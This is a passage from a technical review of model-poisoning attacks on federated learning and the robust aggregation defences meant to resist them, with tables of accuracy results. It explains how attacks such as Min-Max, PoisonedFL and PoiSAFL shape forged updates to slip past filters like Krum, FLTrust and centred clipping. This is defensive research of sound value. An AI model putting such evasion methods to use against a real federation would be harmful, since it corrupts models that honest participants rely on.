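A forged gradient satisfies the Min-Sum condition if it is no further from the average of the honest gradients than the most distant honest one. This is because the sum of squared distances from any vector to the honest gradients equals a constant plus the number of honest gradients times the vector's squared distance from their average. In the ten-client example, both conditions let the attackers go down to $\mu - 0.8$, the lowest honest value, whereas the small-shift attack with $z=1$ stopped at $\mu - 0.5$.

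The next table shows by how many percentage points each attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 50 clients holding similar data. A fifth of the clients were malicious and did not know the honest clients' gradients. The attack by Fang and colleagues and the tailored attack both use knowledge of the server's aggregation rule.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack (%) | Small shift | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Fang and colleagues | Tailored to the rule |
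|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5 | 18.1 | 13.7 | 30.2 | 19.8 | 43.1 |
| MultiKrum | 67.6 | 19.7 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 11.2 | 35.3 |
| Bulyan | 66.9 | 30.0 | 40.6 | 41.1 | 11.8 | 34.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7 | 19.4 | 38.7 | 27.9 | 12.9 | 45.0 |
| Median | 65.5 | 19.7 | 34.1 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 39.1 |

Attackers usually gained little from knowing the honest gradients. When clients have similar data, the attackers' own gradients are a fair sample of everyone's. Krum was an exception in several tests, perhaps because attackers have to get a single vector selected, which makes exact knowledge more useful.

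The attacks did far more damage under some rules when the data was different. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in which each client holds one person's writing, Min-Max cut MultiKrum's accuracy from 86.6 per cent to about 7, even when the attacker did not know the honest gradients. Under Krum, it reduced accuracy by about one point, because the honest gradients were so widely spread that the forged ones could lie far out, where Krum discarded them.

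These attacks don't always do harm. The small-shift attack raised Krum's accuracy by more than 15 points on a dataset of shopping records. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr think the small noise acted as regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Attacks were also weaker when the server selected only ten of the 50 clients each round. When the attacker knew the honest gradients, the tailored attack on the trimmed mean then lowered accuracy by 14 points instead of 46, because the server selected few attackers in many rounds.

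### Filtering along the direction of greatest disagreement

To counter their own attacks, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed a spectral filter called divide-and-conquer, or DnC. Forged gradients that move the average must differ from honest ones in some direction, and several attackers pushing the same way increase the variance in that direction. The server finds the direction in which the updates vary most, measures how far each update is from the average in that direction, and removes the farthest ones. To save computation, it does this on a random sample of 10,000 parameters.

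The supporting lemma says that the filter can separate the two groups if

$$\|\mu_B - \mu_M\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\mu_B$ and $\mu_M$ are the average honest and malicious gradients, $\varepsilon$ is the malicious share, and $\sigma^2$ limits the variance within either group in any direction. With a fifth of the clients malicious, the averages must be about $5.5\sigma$ apart. A shift of $0.3\sigma$ in one parameter is far too small. But if honest updates vary equally in all directions, the same shift in 10,000 parameters adds up to $30\sigma$, so the large number of parameters that hides the forgery from Krum helps this filter find it.

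The calculation fails when honest clients disagree strongly in a few directions, since $\sigma$ is then much larger and the direction of greatest variance may reflect honest differences. The experiments are consistent with this. When clients had similar data, no attack reduced DnC's accuracy by more than 6.3 points, even though the attackers knew every honest gradient and one attack was designed against DnC. On FEMNIST, attackers who knew every honest gradient reduced accuracy from 86.6 to 7.3 per cent, while those who did not know the honest gradients reduced it by at most 12.7 points.

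Xu and colleagues later found that DnC could also fail when clients had similar data. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell from 93 per cent to 47 under the small-shift attack and 35 under Min-Sum. A hybrid attack, in which some attackers send forged gradients and the rest pull the plain average to the same point, reduced accuracy to 37. As in the original tests, the attackers knew every honest gradient, but Xu and colleagues used a different network. They call DnC unstable during training but don't explain why their results differ so much from the original ones.

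All these failures involved attackers who knew every honest gradient. Encrypted traffic makes those gradients hard to obtain, but it offers less protection when clients have similar data, because attackers can then estimate the honest gradients from their own data.

### Forging without training data

An attacker can also use fake clients instead of real ones. *MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) assumes an attacker who adds them to the federation, for instance by running many emulated phones on one computer. The fake clients have no training data. The attacker knows neither the server's aggregation rule nor its learning rate, and sees only the shared model that the server sends to the clients. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) places this attack at the bottom of the range of knowledge and ability that attacks require.

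In Cao and Gong's experiments, fake clients pulled the shared model towards a fixed, useless model, such as one with random parameters, without estimating an honest gradient. Sending random noise or reversing the shared model's last change had little effect under robust aggregation rules, probably because the direction changed from round to round and the shifts cancelled out. With 10 per cent fake clients, the fixed target lowered the accuracy of a model trained on shopping records by 32 per cent under the trimmed mean, even though the server knew how many fake clients there were.

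These forged vectors can bias the trimmed mean even if they do not resemble honest ones. In the ten-client example, if both attackers send enormous negative numbers, the server discards them, but it also discards the two highest honest values, so the result is still 0.22 too low. This small bias matters if it is in the same direction every round.

Cao and Gong argue that fake clients are much cheaper than compromised ones, which may make up only 0.01 per cent of a large federation. One defence is to check the clients rather than their updates. The remote attestation in Google's system, for example, ought to exclude emulated phones. Filtering updates can also help. In later tests in *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026), fake clients ruined the model under plain averaging but often did little damage under stronger defences.

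### Attackers who do not cooperate

Mouri and colleagues asked whether compromised clients need to communicate. Most attacks are designed for clients that pool their gradients and send nearly identical forgeries, which requires a network that firewalls might detect. In their attack, XFED, malware on each device alters that device's update independently. It can use the local data and the shared models the device has received, but not other clients' updates or any knowledge of the server's rule.

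The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on handwritten digits when a fifth of the clients were malicious or fake. The XFED column shows results for the version of XFED that did more damage overall. The Min-Max attackers shared their gradients with one another.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack (%) | XFED | Min-Max | Fake clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 95.0 | 81.4 | 17.7 | 84.9 |
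| Median | 94.6 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 5.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.7 | 15.2 | 13.6 | 5.6 |
| MultiKrum | 94.6 | 12.5 | 9.1 | 5.6 |
| SignGuard | 95.3 | 81.2 | 25.2 | 4.0 |
| FLTrust | 95.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 5.0 |

SignGuard thus failed against attackers who knew almost nothing, although it had withstood others who knew every honest gradient. The direction of the forgery probably explains this. Mouri and colleagues define a client's update as its whole local model, and this version of XFED shifts that model towards zero. Shrinking all parameters in proportion changes none of their signs, so counting signs does not reveal the forgery. The direction may also explain why the attackers do not need to communicate. Their local models all start from the same shared model, so by shrinking them, the attackers all push the aggregate in roughly the same direction.

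Min-Max also hurt SignGuard here, but it had no effect on this task in the tests by Xu and colleagues. Xu and colleagues used the standard deviation as the harmful direction, which changes the sign counts; other directions may not change them. They also reported the best accuracy during training, while Mouri and colleagues averaged accuracy over the last tenth of the rounds, which makes late damage more visible.

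XFED was not the strongest attack in every test. On the same digits, the trimmed mean lost 21 points under the attack by Fang and colleagues and 15 under XFED, though Fang's attacker had the advantage of knowing the aggregation rule. Mouri and colleagues did not test DnC.

The attack is also less practical than its lack of coordination suggests. In a federation of a million phones, infecting a fifth still means infecting 200,000 devices. Mouri and colleagues consider this feasible because malware has spread widely before without central control, but their results come from simulations.

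### Reference data held by the server

FLTrust was the only defence that consistently limited the damage in the tests by Mouri and colleagues. Across eight combinations of dataset and model, no attack reduced its performance by more than about 12 points. FLTrust compares clients' gradients with a reference gradient computed from the server's own clean data, so attackers cannot shift that reference. *FLTrust* (2020) reports that, in the original experiments, models trained with the defence under attacks designed against it were as good as those trained by plain averaging without an attack, even with a large fraction of malicious clients.

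How much clean data helps depends on how the server uses it. Fang and colleagues proposed testing each update on 100 validation examples. The server computes the new model with and without the update, then rejects the updates that raise the loss most. Against forged updates designed to defeat the trimmed mean, this reduced the digit classifier's error from 23 to 12 per cent, the same as without an attack. Against those designed to defeat Krum, it reduced the error only from 72 to 58 per cent. A variant that used the error rate instead of the loss sometimes made the model worse, probably because it removed honest updates.

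Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found a more basic flaw in this test. If the robust rule already ignores a group of huge forged vectors, leaving one out barely changes the result. The test therefore gives forged and honest updates similar scores and may keep some of the forged ones. In their experiments, this reduced the model to random guessing. That seems to depend on averaging the remaining updates. Fang and colleagues instead apply a robust rule to them, which should reject the huge vectors again.

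The main objection to reference data is that the server may not have any. The server can collect examples from volunteers or buy them, so holding such data need not violate the principle that clients' data stay with the clients, although Mouri and colleagues argue that it does. Xu and colleagues raise a more serious doubt, which is that the server may be unable to obtain data that represent all the clients. A hospital federation, for example, might have reference scans from one hospital whose patients differ from those at the other hospitals. The server would then trust the clients most like that hospital and could reject honest updates from the others.

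## Experiments on timing within and between rounds

A server with reference data can judge each update on its own. Without such data, it has to compare updates with one another or with earlier ones, and an attacker can use timing to exploit either comparison. An attacker who sends last in a round can tailor a forged update to the honest ones, and one who takes part in hundreds of rounds can do damage in steps too small to detect.

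### Sending first or last

Cryptographers call an attacker "rushing" if it can wait for everyone else's messages in a round before sending its own. Suppose a federation has eight honest clients, whose updates spread up to 0.8 on either side of their average, and two attackers that want to send the lowest value within that spread. If the attackers go last, they can send exactly 0.8 below the average. If they go first, they have to guess the average, and a guess of 1 leads them to send 0.2. If the honest average is actually 1.3, the forged updates lie 1.1 below it and stand out. If it is 0.7, they lie only 0.5 below it and do less harm than they could.

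Published attacks differ in how much they require.

| What the attacker knows about this round's honest updates | Attacks |
|---|---|
| All of them | Setting the average to an exact value; the reversed average in *Fall of Empires*; the strongest versions of Min-Max, Min-Sum and the attack by Fang and colleagues |
| An estimate from the attackers' own data | The small shift in *A Little Is Enough*; weaker versions of Min-Max, Min-Sum and the attack by Fang and colleagues |
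| Nothing | Sign flipping, rescaling, fake clients with a fixed target, XFED |

Ordinary clients can rarely see the honest updates before sending their own. Encryption hides those updates from them, and a client that waits may miss the round if the server stops once it has enough updates. This is more realistic on a blockchain with unencrypted models, or for an attacker who controls a machine that combines updates.

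Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, tested a substitute for seeing the honest updates. Their attackers used the shared models from the first 40 rounds to reconstruct artificial training images, then trained on those images to estimate the honest updates. When the server used the median, the model misread 4.7 per cent of handwritten digits both without an attack and under the attack by Fang and colleagues with artificial data, compared with 8.4 per cent when the attackers saw every honest update. With the trimmed mean, the error was 5.5 per cent with artificial data and 5.7 per cent with the real updates, against 2.1 per cent without an attack. Seeing the honest updates before attacking therefore helped much more under the median than under the trimmed mean.

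### How small biases add up

If attackers shift a parameter by 0.1 in the same direction for 100 rounds, the shifts sum to 10. If they choose the direction at random each round, the typical sum is only $0.1\sqrt{100} = 1$, because most of the shifts cancel. Attackers who are active in only half the rounds but always shift the parameter in the same direction still reach a sum of 5.

*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the small-shift attack from *A Little Is Enough* depends on shifting updates in a similar direction every round. The attack bases its shifts on the standard deviations of honest clients' updates. These change slowly during training, so the shifts in successive rounds were almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.94. The researchers then reversed the shift every other round without changing its size. Under the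 trimmed mean, the original attack disrupted training, but the model converged normally when the shifts alternated.

The sum of 10 overstates the damage when honest clients push back. Suppose a parameter's best value is 0 and the honest gradient at $\theta$ is $c\theta$, where $c$ measures how sharply the loss curves. With a learning rate of 1 and a bias of 0.1,

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - (c\,\theta_t - 0.1)$$

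The parameter stops moving when $c\theta = 0.1$. It never exceeds 0.1 if $c$ is 1, but if $c$ is 0.01 it approaches 10 and reaches 6.3 after 100 rounds. A persistent bias is therefore most dangerous where the loss is nearly flat.

### An attack that keeps its direction

*Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2024) describes most defences as built for short-sighted attacks that aim to do as much harm as possible in the current round. Xie, Fang and Gong argue that such attacks largely cancel themselves out across rounds. They counted how often the entries in a malicious update changed sign from one round to the next. Random signs would change half the time. For Cao and Gong's fixed-target attack, the rate was always above 35 per cent, probably because parameters overshot the target and the attackers pushed them back. For the attack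 by Fang and colleagues, the rate was about 10 per cent for nearly 1,000 rounds, during which the model performed badly. It then rose above 40 per cent, and the model recovered.

Their own attack, PoisonedFL, uses the same random direction throughout, defined by a plus or minus sign for each parameter. The fake clients need no training data and don't see honest updates. They estimate the usual size of honest updates from the latest change in the shared model, and send smaller updates if the model is not moving in the chosen direction. The attacker does not have to know which direction is harmful, because moving a network far enough in almost any random direction makes it useless.

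In the main tests, 240 fake clients joined 1,200 honest ones, and the server selected a tenth of the clients each round. The table shows the percentage of handwritten digits that the model misclassified. In the first two attacks, the attacker had the advantage of seeing every honest update.

| Defence | No attack | Fang and colleagues | Min-Max | Fixed target | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
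| MultiKrum | 2.1 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 75.3 |
| Median | 4.7 | 8.4 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 86.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 11.3 | 88.7 |
| Norm clipping | 2.3 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 31.0 | 90.3 |
| FLTrust | 3.4 | 4.0 | 12.6 | 3.4 | 88.7 |
| FLDetector | 4.7 | 4.7 | 95.2 | 4.7 | 90.0 |

Across five datasets and nine aggregation methods, PoisonedFL raised the model's error to roughly 90 per cent, the rate for random guessing, or higher in 29 of 45 combinations. The mildest result was on shopping records with FLAME, a defence that clusters and clips updates, where the error rose from 12 to 28 per cent.

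FLTrust's failure is surprising because the defence held up well against XFED and the other attacks that Mouri and colleagues tried. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to the server's reference gradient, so FLTrust should give it little weight in any one round, but that may be enough if the malicious updates push in the same direction every round. FLDetector flags clients whose updates are inconsistent over time, and PoisonedFL's updates are unusually consistent.

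A variant that sent enormous updates worked about as well as the original attack against the median, the trimmed mean and norm clipping. These rules limit how far an attacker can move the model in each round, but not in which direction. MultiKrum and FLDetector, which discard whole updates, resisted the enormous updates much better.

Xie, Fang and Gong also tried three defences designed against PoisonedFL. One flagged clients whose updates hardly changed sign, and another flagged clients whose updates were nearly identical. Both accurately identified clients running the original attack, but failed when the researchers made the fake updates slightly less regular. The third shrank the model's total movement since the start of training, which lowered the error but left it high because the direction of movement stayed the same. The eight defences in the main tests did not include client momentum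 or centred clipping, the two best-known methods designed for attacks that build up over time.

### What a filter without memory cannot see

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) introduced those two methods and proved that a server needs some form of memory. Suppose nine clients send 0 and one sends 1.6. If the outlier comes from an attacker, the true gradient is 0, but if honest gradients are occasionally that large, it is about 0.16. The server cannot tell which is true from one round's updates. Over many rounds, it could check whether the outlier always comes from the same client, but Krum, the median and the trimmed mean ignore which client sent each update.

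The theorem covers every method whose result stays the same when the clients' updates are shuffled within each round. For any such method, there is a training problem on which the expected loss stays above the minimum by at least a constant times

$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

however long training lasts. Here $\delta$ is the share of attackers, $\sigma^2$ the variance of honest gradients and $\mu$ the curvature of the loss. The simple model above gives the same expression. A bias $b$ moves a parameter to $b/\mu$, which costs $b^2/(2\mu)$ in loss, and attackers can hide a bias of about $\sqrt{\delta}\,\sigma$ in the noise.

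The proof requires at least $4(1+\log t)$ attackers for $t$ rounds, presumably so that they can imitate the random variation in the number of honest outliers. For 1,000 rounds, that means 32 attackers, so the theorem does not strictly apply to ten clients.

Memory also fails if the attackers change identity. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that when a different set of clients can be malicious in each round, the limit applies to every algorithm. They suggest registering participants in advance, which is easier with hospitals than with phones.

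### Momentum at the client

The remedy they propose is for each client to send a running average of its gradients, called momentum, instead of the latest gradient. It works like the average that Reddi and colleagues keep at the server: the latest gradient has weight $1-\beta$, and the weights of older ones shrink by a factor of $\beta$ each round. If the noise in each gradient is independent, its variance in the long run shrinks by the sum of the squared weights:

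$$(1-\beta)^2\,(1+\beta^2+\beta^4+\dots) = \frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.9$, momentum multiplies the variance by about 0.05, so the standard deviation falls to 23 per cent of what it was. If honest gradients had a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard deviation of their momentum is about 0.11. Two attackers in ten who stay one standard deviation below the mean can then lower the average by 0.023 instead of 0.1. If they keep sending values 0.5 below the mean, they are more than four standard deviations from it and easy to spot.

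Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, with momentum, the average squared gradient shrinks towards zero as training continues, even with attackers present, if the server uses a suitable robust rule and all clients draw their data from the same distribution. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, the same researchers call the assumption of a shared distribution very unrealistic.

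Momentum averages out the noise from sampling a client's data, but not lasting differences between clients. Suppose the total standard deviation is 0.5, with 0.4 from lasting differences and 0.3 from sampling (their variances add). Momentum with $\beta=0.9$ reduces the sampling part to 0.07, but the total is still 0.41, so the attackers' room to deviate shrinks by only about a fifth.

Clients also have to take part often, because a phone that the server selects only once has no earlier gradients to average. *DP-BREM* (2025), which combines client momentum with differential privacy (noise that protects individual records), is meant for federations of organisations, where infrequent participation is less of a problem.

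### Centred clipping and its limits

Centred clipping, also from Karimireddy and colleagues, limits an update's distance from the previous aggregate $v$ instead of its length. The new aggregate is

$$v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(m_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|m_i - v\|}\right)$$

where $m_i$ is the momentum that client $i$ sends and $\tau$ is the greatest distance the server allows. If $v$ is 1, $\tau$ is 0.5, nine clients send 1 and one sends −19, the server treats the −19 as 0.5 and the aggregate is 0.95. If this continues, the aggregate settles at 0.944. The attacker moves the reference point slightly, and the honest clients keep pulling it back.

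Unlike Krum or the median, centred clipping never discards an unusual update completely. In one test without attackers, each handwritten digit was half as common in the data as the one before. The model trained with the median learned only the two most common digits, which made up 75 per cent of the examples, while the imbalance did not affect centred clipping.

The proven guarantee is weak. It holds only when at most 10 per cent of clients are attackers, and at that share the error can be up to 20 times the typical distance between two honest updates. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to improve the constants, and the rule did far better in practice. With 25 clients learning to classify CIFAR-10 images, momentum helped every rule they tested against most attacks, and centred clipping with momentum was best in almost all experiments. Under the small-shift attack with five attackers,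 it performed almost as well as training without an attack.

Those attackers, however, placed their forgeries near the current honest average. Özfatura and colleagues placed theirs near the previous aggregate, which the server uses as its reference point, and pushed them at right angles to it. Their attackers knew the honest clients' data, but needed only the broadcast models and the learning rate to work out the previous aggregate. With five attackers among 25 clients and the strongest momentum ($\beta=0.99$), accuracy under centred clipping fell by nearly 35 per cent on CIFAR-10 and by 40 per cent on CIFAR-100, a harder task with 100 classes.

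Momentum also helped the attackers keep their updates pointing in a consistent direction. As $\beta$ rose from 0 to 0.99, the cosine similarity between successive small-shift attacks rose from 0.94 to 0.999. Checking the direction of updates against the previous aggregate would have flagged honest clients instead of attackers. In one setting, the average cosine similarity was 0.77 for the forged updates and 0.2 for the honest ones.

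The choice of $\tau$ also matters more than the original tests suggested. Centred clipping failed on CIFAR-10 even without attackers when $\tau$ was 0.1, training used momentum and each client had different data, probably because it shrank honest updates too much.

Özfatura and colleagues propose a defence that sorts clients into random groups and clips their updates one group after another, moving the reference point each time. The server draws the groups after the updates arrive, so even an attacker who sends last cannot predict the reference points. With $\beta=0.9$, the defence brought accuracy on CIFAR-10 close to its level without an attack. It works less well when attackers end up in several of the clusters from which the server forms the groups, and the tests did not include attackers who adapted to the defence.

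### Training with late updates

In the setups described so far, the server waits for all selected clients. In asynchronous training, it applies each update as soon as it arrives, so slow clients don't hold up the others. In semi-asynchronous training, it collects updates for a fixed time, or until it has enough, and then combines them. In both cases, a client may have started from an old version of the model. Its update is then stale and differs from the others even if the client is honest.

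Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PoiSAFL*, designed an attack on semi-asynchronous training that disguises malicious updates as stale ones. The attackers first train a model to give wrong answers, then derive malicious local models from it. They keep each local model's errors and its distance from the shared model no greater than a server might expect from an honest but outdated client. The attackers do not know the defence or the honest clients' updates.

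The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on pictures of clothing when a fifth of the 60 clients were malicious and all clients had similar data. The attack lasted for the final 50 of 150 rounds.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack (%) | Small shift | Min-Sum | PoiSAFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 89.1 | 4.5 | 7.1 | 58.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 89.9 | 4.4 | 11.8 | 36.2 |
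| Norm clipping | 89.8 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 12.7 |
| Rejecting updates that raise the loss | 89.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 47.8 |
| Rejecting models with uncertain predictions | 89.3 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 48.4 |
| AFLGuard (compares with clean data) | 89.9 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 17.6 |

Part of the advantage comes from speed. Honest clients needed between one and six time units to train, while PoiSAFL's attackers reported every unit. By a rough calculation, about 20 of the 48 honest clients reported in a typical round, alongside all 12 attackers, so a fifth of the clients sent nearly two-fifths of the updates. In the other attacks, malicious clients were as slow as honest ones, so the differences in the table reflect speed as well as the forged updates. Pang and colleagues also attribute part of the advantage to the malicious models' effects accumulating, because the models all come from the same source and push in the same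 direction each round.

PoiSAFL was not always the strongest attack. Under FLARE, a defence that examines the network's second-to-last layer, it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 22 points, while simple label flipping reduced it by 45. PoiSAFL's effect grew as the server accepted older updates, which fits the idea that staleness helps hide malicious updates.

In fully asynchronous training, the server receives one update at a time and has no other current updates to compare it with. *SecureAFL* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates what the other clients would have sent, extrapolating each client's update from its earlier ones and from how the model has changed since. The server then takes the median of these estimates and the new update, but excludes the new update if the client's gradient has changed unusually fast compared with the model.

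They tested it with delays of up to ten rounds and 50 clients, a fifth of them malicious from the first round. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that the model misclassified.

| Method | No attack | Sign flip | Random noise | Min-Max | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 22 | 48 | 80 | 84 | 86 |
| Kardam | 25 | 33 | 45 | 82 | 87 |
| Zeno++ (uses clean data) | 23 | 33 | 33 | 34 | 32 |
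| AFLGuard (uses clean data) | 25 | 37 | 37 | 39 | 37 |
| SecureAFL | 23 | 29 | 30 | 32 | 35 |

SecureAFL nearly matched or beat the two defences that had 100 clean examples. On pictures of clothing, it stayed accurate with delays of up to 50 rounds. Both the estimates and the filter were necessary. On the same pictures, the error under the Min-Max attack was 15 per cent with the full system, 87 per cent without the estimates and 90 per cent without the filter.

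The estimates are rough, with an average error of 81 per cent of the true update's length early in training and still 59 per cent near the end. The median seems to work anyway, perhaps because it needs only most estimates to be roughly right. The estimates for malicious clients extrapolate from malicious updates, so they remain harmful, and the guarantee still requires an honest majority.

Gao and colleagues did not test SecureAFL against PoiSAFL, an attack they mistakenly list as a defence. In their simulation, they also chose the reporting client at random each round, so no attacker could gain influence by reporting more often. SecureAFL might withstand that tactic, since each client has only one entry in the median however often it reports.

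### Attacks early and late in training

An early attacker has more rounds to build up a bias, but the honest clients also have more time to repair the damage. Suppose honest training removes 1 per cent of a parameter's error each round. If an attacker shifts the parameter once, in round 50 of 500, about 1 per cent of the error remains at the end, compared with about 60 per cent if the same shift happens in round 450. A dishonest server that alters the model after the last round leaves no time for repair.

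Honest gradients shrink as training goes on, which also helps attackers who start late. After a model had already trained for 100 rounds, PoiSAFL ruined it in only the last 50.

The calculation assumes that training always returns to the same solution, but early interference might permanently steer a neural network to a worse one. Researchers call a phase in which interference has such lasting effects a critical learning period. The recovery under the attack by Fang and colleagues is some evidence against a strong effect. After nearly 1,000 bad rounds, the digit model ended with an error of 5.7 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent without an attack. Because the attack never stopped, the remaining gap could come from early damage or continuing interference. Recognising handwritten digits is also an easy task, and a model might not recover as well on a harder one.

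Early attacks pose a separate problem for defences that must learn what normal updates look like. *GShield* (2025) assumes that no attackers are present in an initial phase and uses the updates from that phase as a baseline. If an attacker joins at the start, their updates could become part of the baseline.

*DROP* (2025) reports that FLAME and another defence, FLIP, suppressed backdoors at first but became less effective over later rounds. A test that stopped early would not show this decline. In *DROP*'s own tests on CIFAR-10, its defence kept the backdoor's success rate between 0.7 and 5.5 per cent across ten training configurations.

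### Attackers who switch on and off

Keeping a memory of past rounds can also help an attacker. If the server gives more influence to clients that have behaved well, an attacker can send honest updates until it is trusted and then poison the model. Client momentum avoids this problem because honest clients average their own gradients across rounds, and the server doesn't give clients more influence for past behaviour.

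Switching attacks on and off also causes errors in filters that expect a steady number of attackers. *EnCAgg* points out that some filters always sort updates into two groups and keep the larger one. In a round without an attack, such a filter throws away honest updates. If all the attackers attack in the same round and outnumber the honest clients, it keeps the malicious group.

In *EnCAgg*, the server judges each round separately, using clients known to be honest as a guide. It reduces each gradient to the two directions in which the gradients differ most and looks for dense clusters, without fixing their number in advance. It then adds artificial points around the edge of the honest cluster and repeats the search. These points can link the cluster to honest clients with unusual data that the first search would have treated as outliers. Because the server ignores clients' past behaviour,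 they cannot build up trust over time, but it also cannot notice a small bias that stays inside the honest cluster and points the same way every round.

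## Systems in which the filter sees only sums or parts

Most filters, including Krum, SignGuard and FLTrust, examine each client's update before the server combines them. This is impossible in some systems because they add the updates together on the way to the server to save radio bandwidth, protect privacy or share the work between machines. For example, a server that receives only the total gets −10 whether nine honest clients each send 1 and an attacker sends −19, or ten honest clients each send −1.

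### Adding updates by radio

Devices on a shared wireless channel normally take turns to transmit, so a round takes longer when more devices take part. In over-the-air computation, they all transmit at once, and the receiver picks up the sum of their overlapping signals. *A Survey on Over-the-Air Computation* (Şahin and Yang, 2022) explains that this saves radio resources whenever the receiver needs only some function of the devices' numbers, as in federated averaging.

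Sifaou and Li (2022), in *Over-The-Air Federated Learning under Byzantine Attacks*, describe how a round works:

1. Each device computes its update as usual.
2. Each device adjusts the strength and timing of its signal to suit its radio channel, so that all the signals arrive equally amplified and aligned. Devices with a very weak channel stay silent, because compensating would take too much power.
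3. The other devices transmit at the same moment, and their signals add up.
4. The server divides what it receives by the number of transmitting devices and a known scale factor, then applies the result to the model.

The server therefore receives

$$y = c\sum_k \Delta_k + z$$

where $\Delta_k$ is device $k$'s update, $c$ is the scale factor and $z$ is radio noise. No single $\Delta_k$ ever reaches it.

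The limit on transmission power does not prevent oversized updates. In the second step, a device with a good channel turns its signal down to match the weakest channel allowed. If a malicious device's channel is ten times stronger than that minimum, the device can transmit at full power, and its signal will arrive at least ten times as strong as an honest device's.

A robust rule is hard to compute by radio. According to Şahin and Yang, one simultaneous transmission can compute any function in which each device transforms its own number, the channel adds the results and the receiver transforms the sum. The average has this form. Other continuous functions of $K$ numbers may require up to $2K+1$ such sums if the transformations must also be continuous, which is more than the $K$ slots the devices would need if they transmitted one at a time.

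Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Machine Learning via Over-the-Air Computation*, approximate the geometric median with several transmissions per round. The server broadcasts a guess $z$, and each device gives its own model $w_k$ a weight that shrinks with its distance from $z$. The devices transmit their weighted models and their weights, and the server divides one sum by the other to get a better guess:

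$$z_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_k \beta_k w_k}{\sum_k \beta_k}, \qquad \beta_k = \frac{1}{\max(\nu, \|z - w_k\|)}$$

The small constant $\nu$ prevents division by zero. Suppose $\nu$ is 0.1, the current guess is 1, nine honest devices hold the value 1 and one outlier holds −19. Each honest device has weight 10 and the outlier has weight 0.05, so the new guess is 0.99.

Each device computes its own weight, so the malicious device can lie about it. If it also claims a weight of 10, the new guess is −1, the same as the plain average. The method did well in simulations with attacks such as flipped labels, but it protects the model only if attackers report their weights honestly.

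### Robust rules on group averages

Sifaou and Li instead give the server several sums. Each round, the server randomly divides the clients into equal groups, and each group transmits in its own time slot. The server turns each group's sum into an average and takes the geometric median of these averages. With 50 clients in ten groups, three attackers can corrupt at most three averages, so at least seven are unaffected.

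In about 77 per cent of rounds, the random draw puts the three attackers in three different groups. Twelve honest clients then share a group with an attacker, and their updates no longer help the model. The guarantee holds as long as there are fewer attackers than half the groups, so tolerating more attackers requires more groups. The table shows the trade-off for 50 clients.

| Groups, and slots per round | Clients per group | Attackers tolerated |
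|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 25 | 2 | 12 |
| 50 | 1 | 24 |

Grouping also weakens the proven bound on the error. For strongly convex losses, Sifaou and Li show that the model approaches the best one, up to a remaining squared distance whose bound is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{2-2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\right)^2$$

where $\alpha$ is the number of attackers divided by the number of groups. This factor is 4 without attackers, about 12 with three attackers in ten groups and 36 with four. If the server saw all 50 updates separately, three attackers would raise it only to 4.6. The real disadvantage is probably smaller, because averaging five clients cancels some of their random differences and the bound takes little account of this.

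In simulations with 20 groups and similar data at every client, the attackers sent large random vectors. Plain over-the-air averaging did badly even with a few attackers, while the grouped version performed almost as well as without an attack, on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

When clients held different data, the geometric median did badly even without attackers, so Sifaou and Li added a resampling step. The server repeatedly averages two or three randomly chosen group averages, then takes the geometric median of these new averages. The table shows a neural network's accuracy on handwritten digits, in per cent, after 500 rounds.

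| Attackers | Different data, no resampling | Different data, averages of two | Different data, averages of three | Similar data, no resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 90.3 | 93.8 | 95.3 |
| 2 | 68.0 | 92.6 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| 5 | 68.1 | 92.8 | 95.5 | 95.3 |

Resampling clearly helps when clients' data differ, but the table provides little evidence about security. For these data, Sifaou and Li used attackers who all copy one honest client. Accuracy rose when the attackers joined, so the attack can't have been very harmful. Resampling also spreads each bad group average over several of the new averages, which reduces the number of attackers the proof allows. With 20 groups and each new average taken over three group averages, the limit is three attackers, so the tests with five exceeded it.

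The limit of one spoiled group per attacker also assumes that attackers transmit only in their own slot. An attacker who transmitted in every slot could add a signal to every group's sum, leaving the server with no clean averages.

### Putting the attackers in one group

Random grouping wastes honest updates because it spreads the attackers out. *Byzantine-Resilient Over-the-Air Federated Learning under Zero-Trust Architecture* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tries to collect them in one group. The server computes its own gradient on a small clean dataset and, as in FLTrust, rejects any group whose sum points too far away from that gradient. A device gains reputation when the server accepts its group and loses it otherwise. Because the groups change, the devices that are most often in rejected groups eventually have the lowest reputations. The server labels these devices as malicious and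 groups them together.

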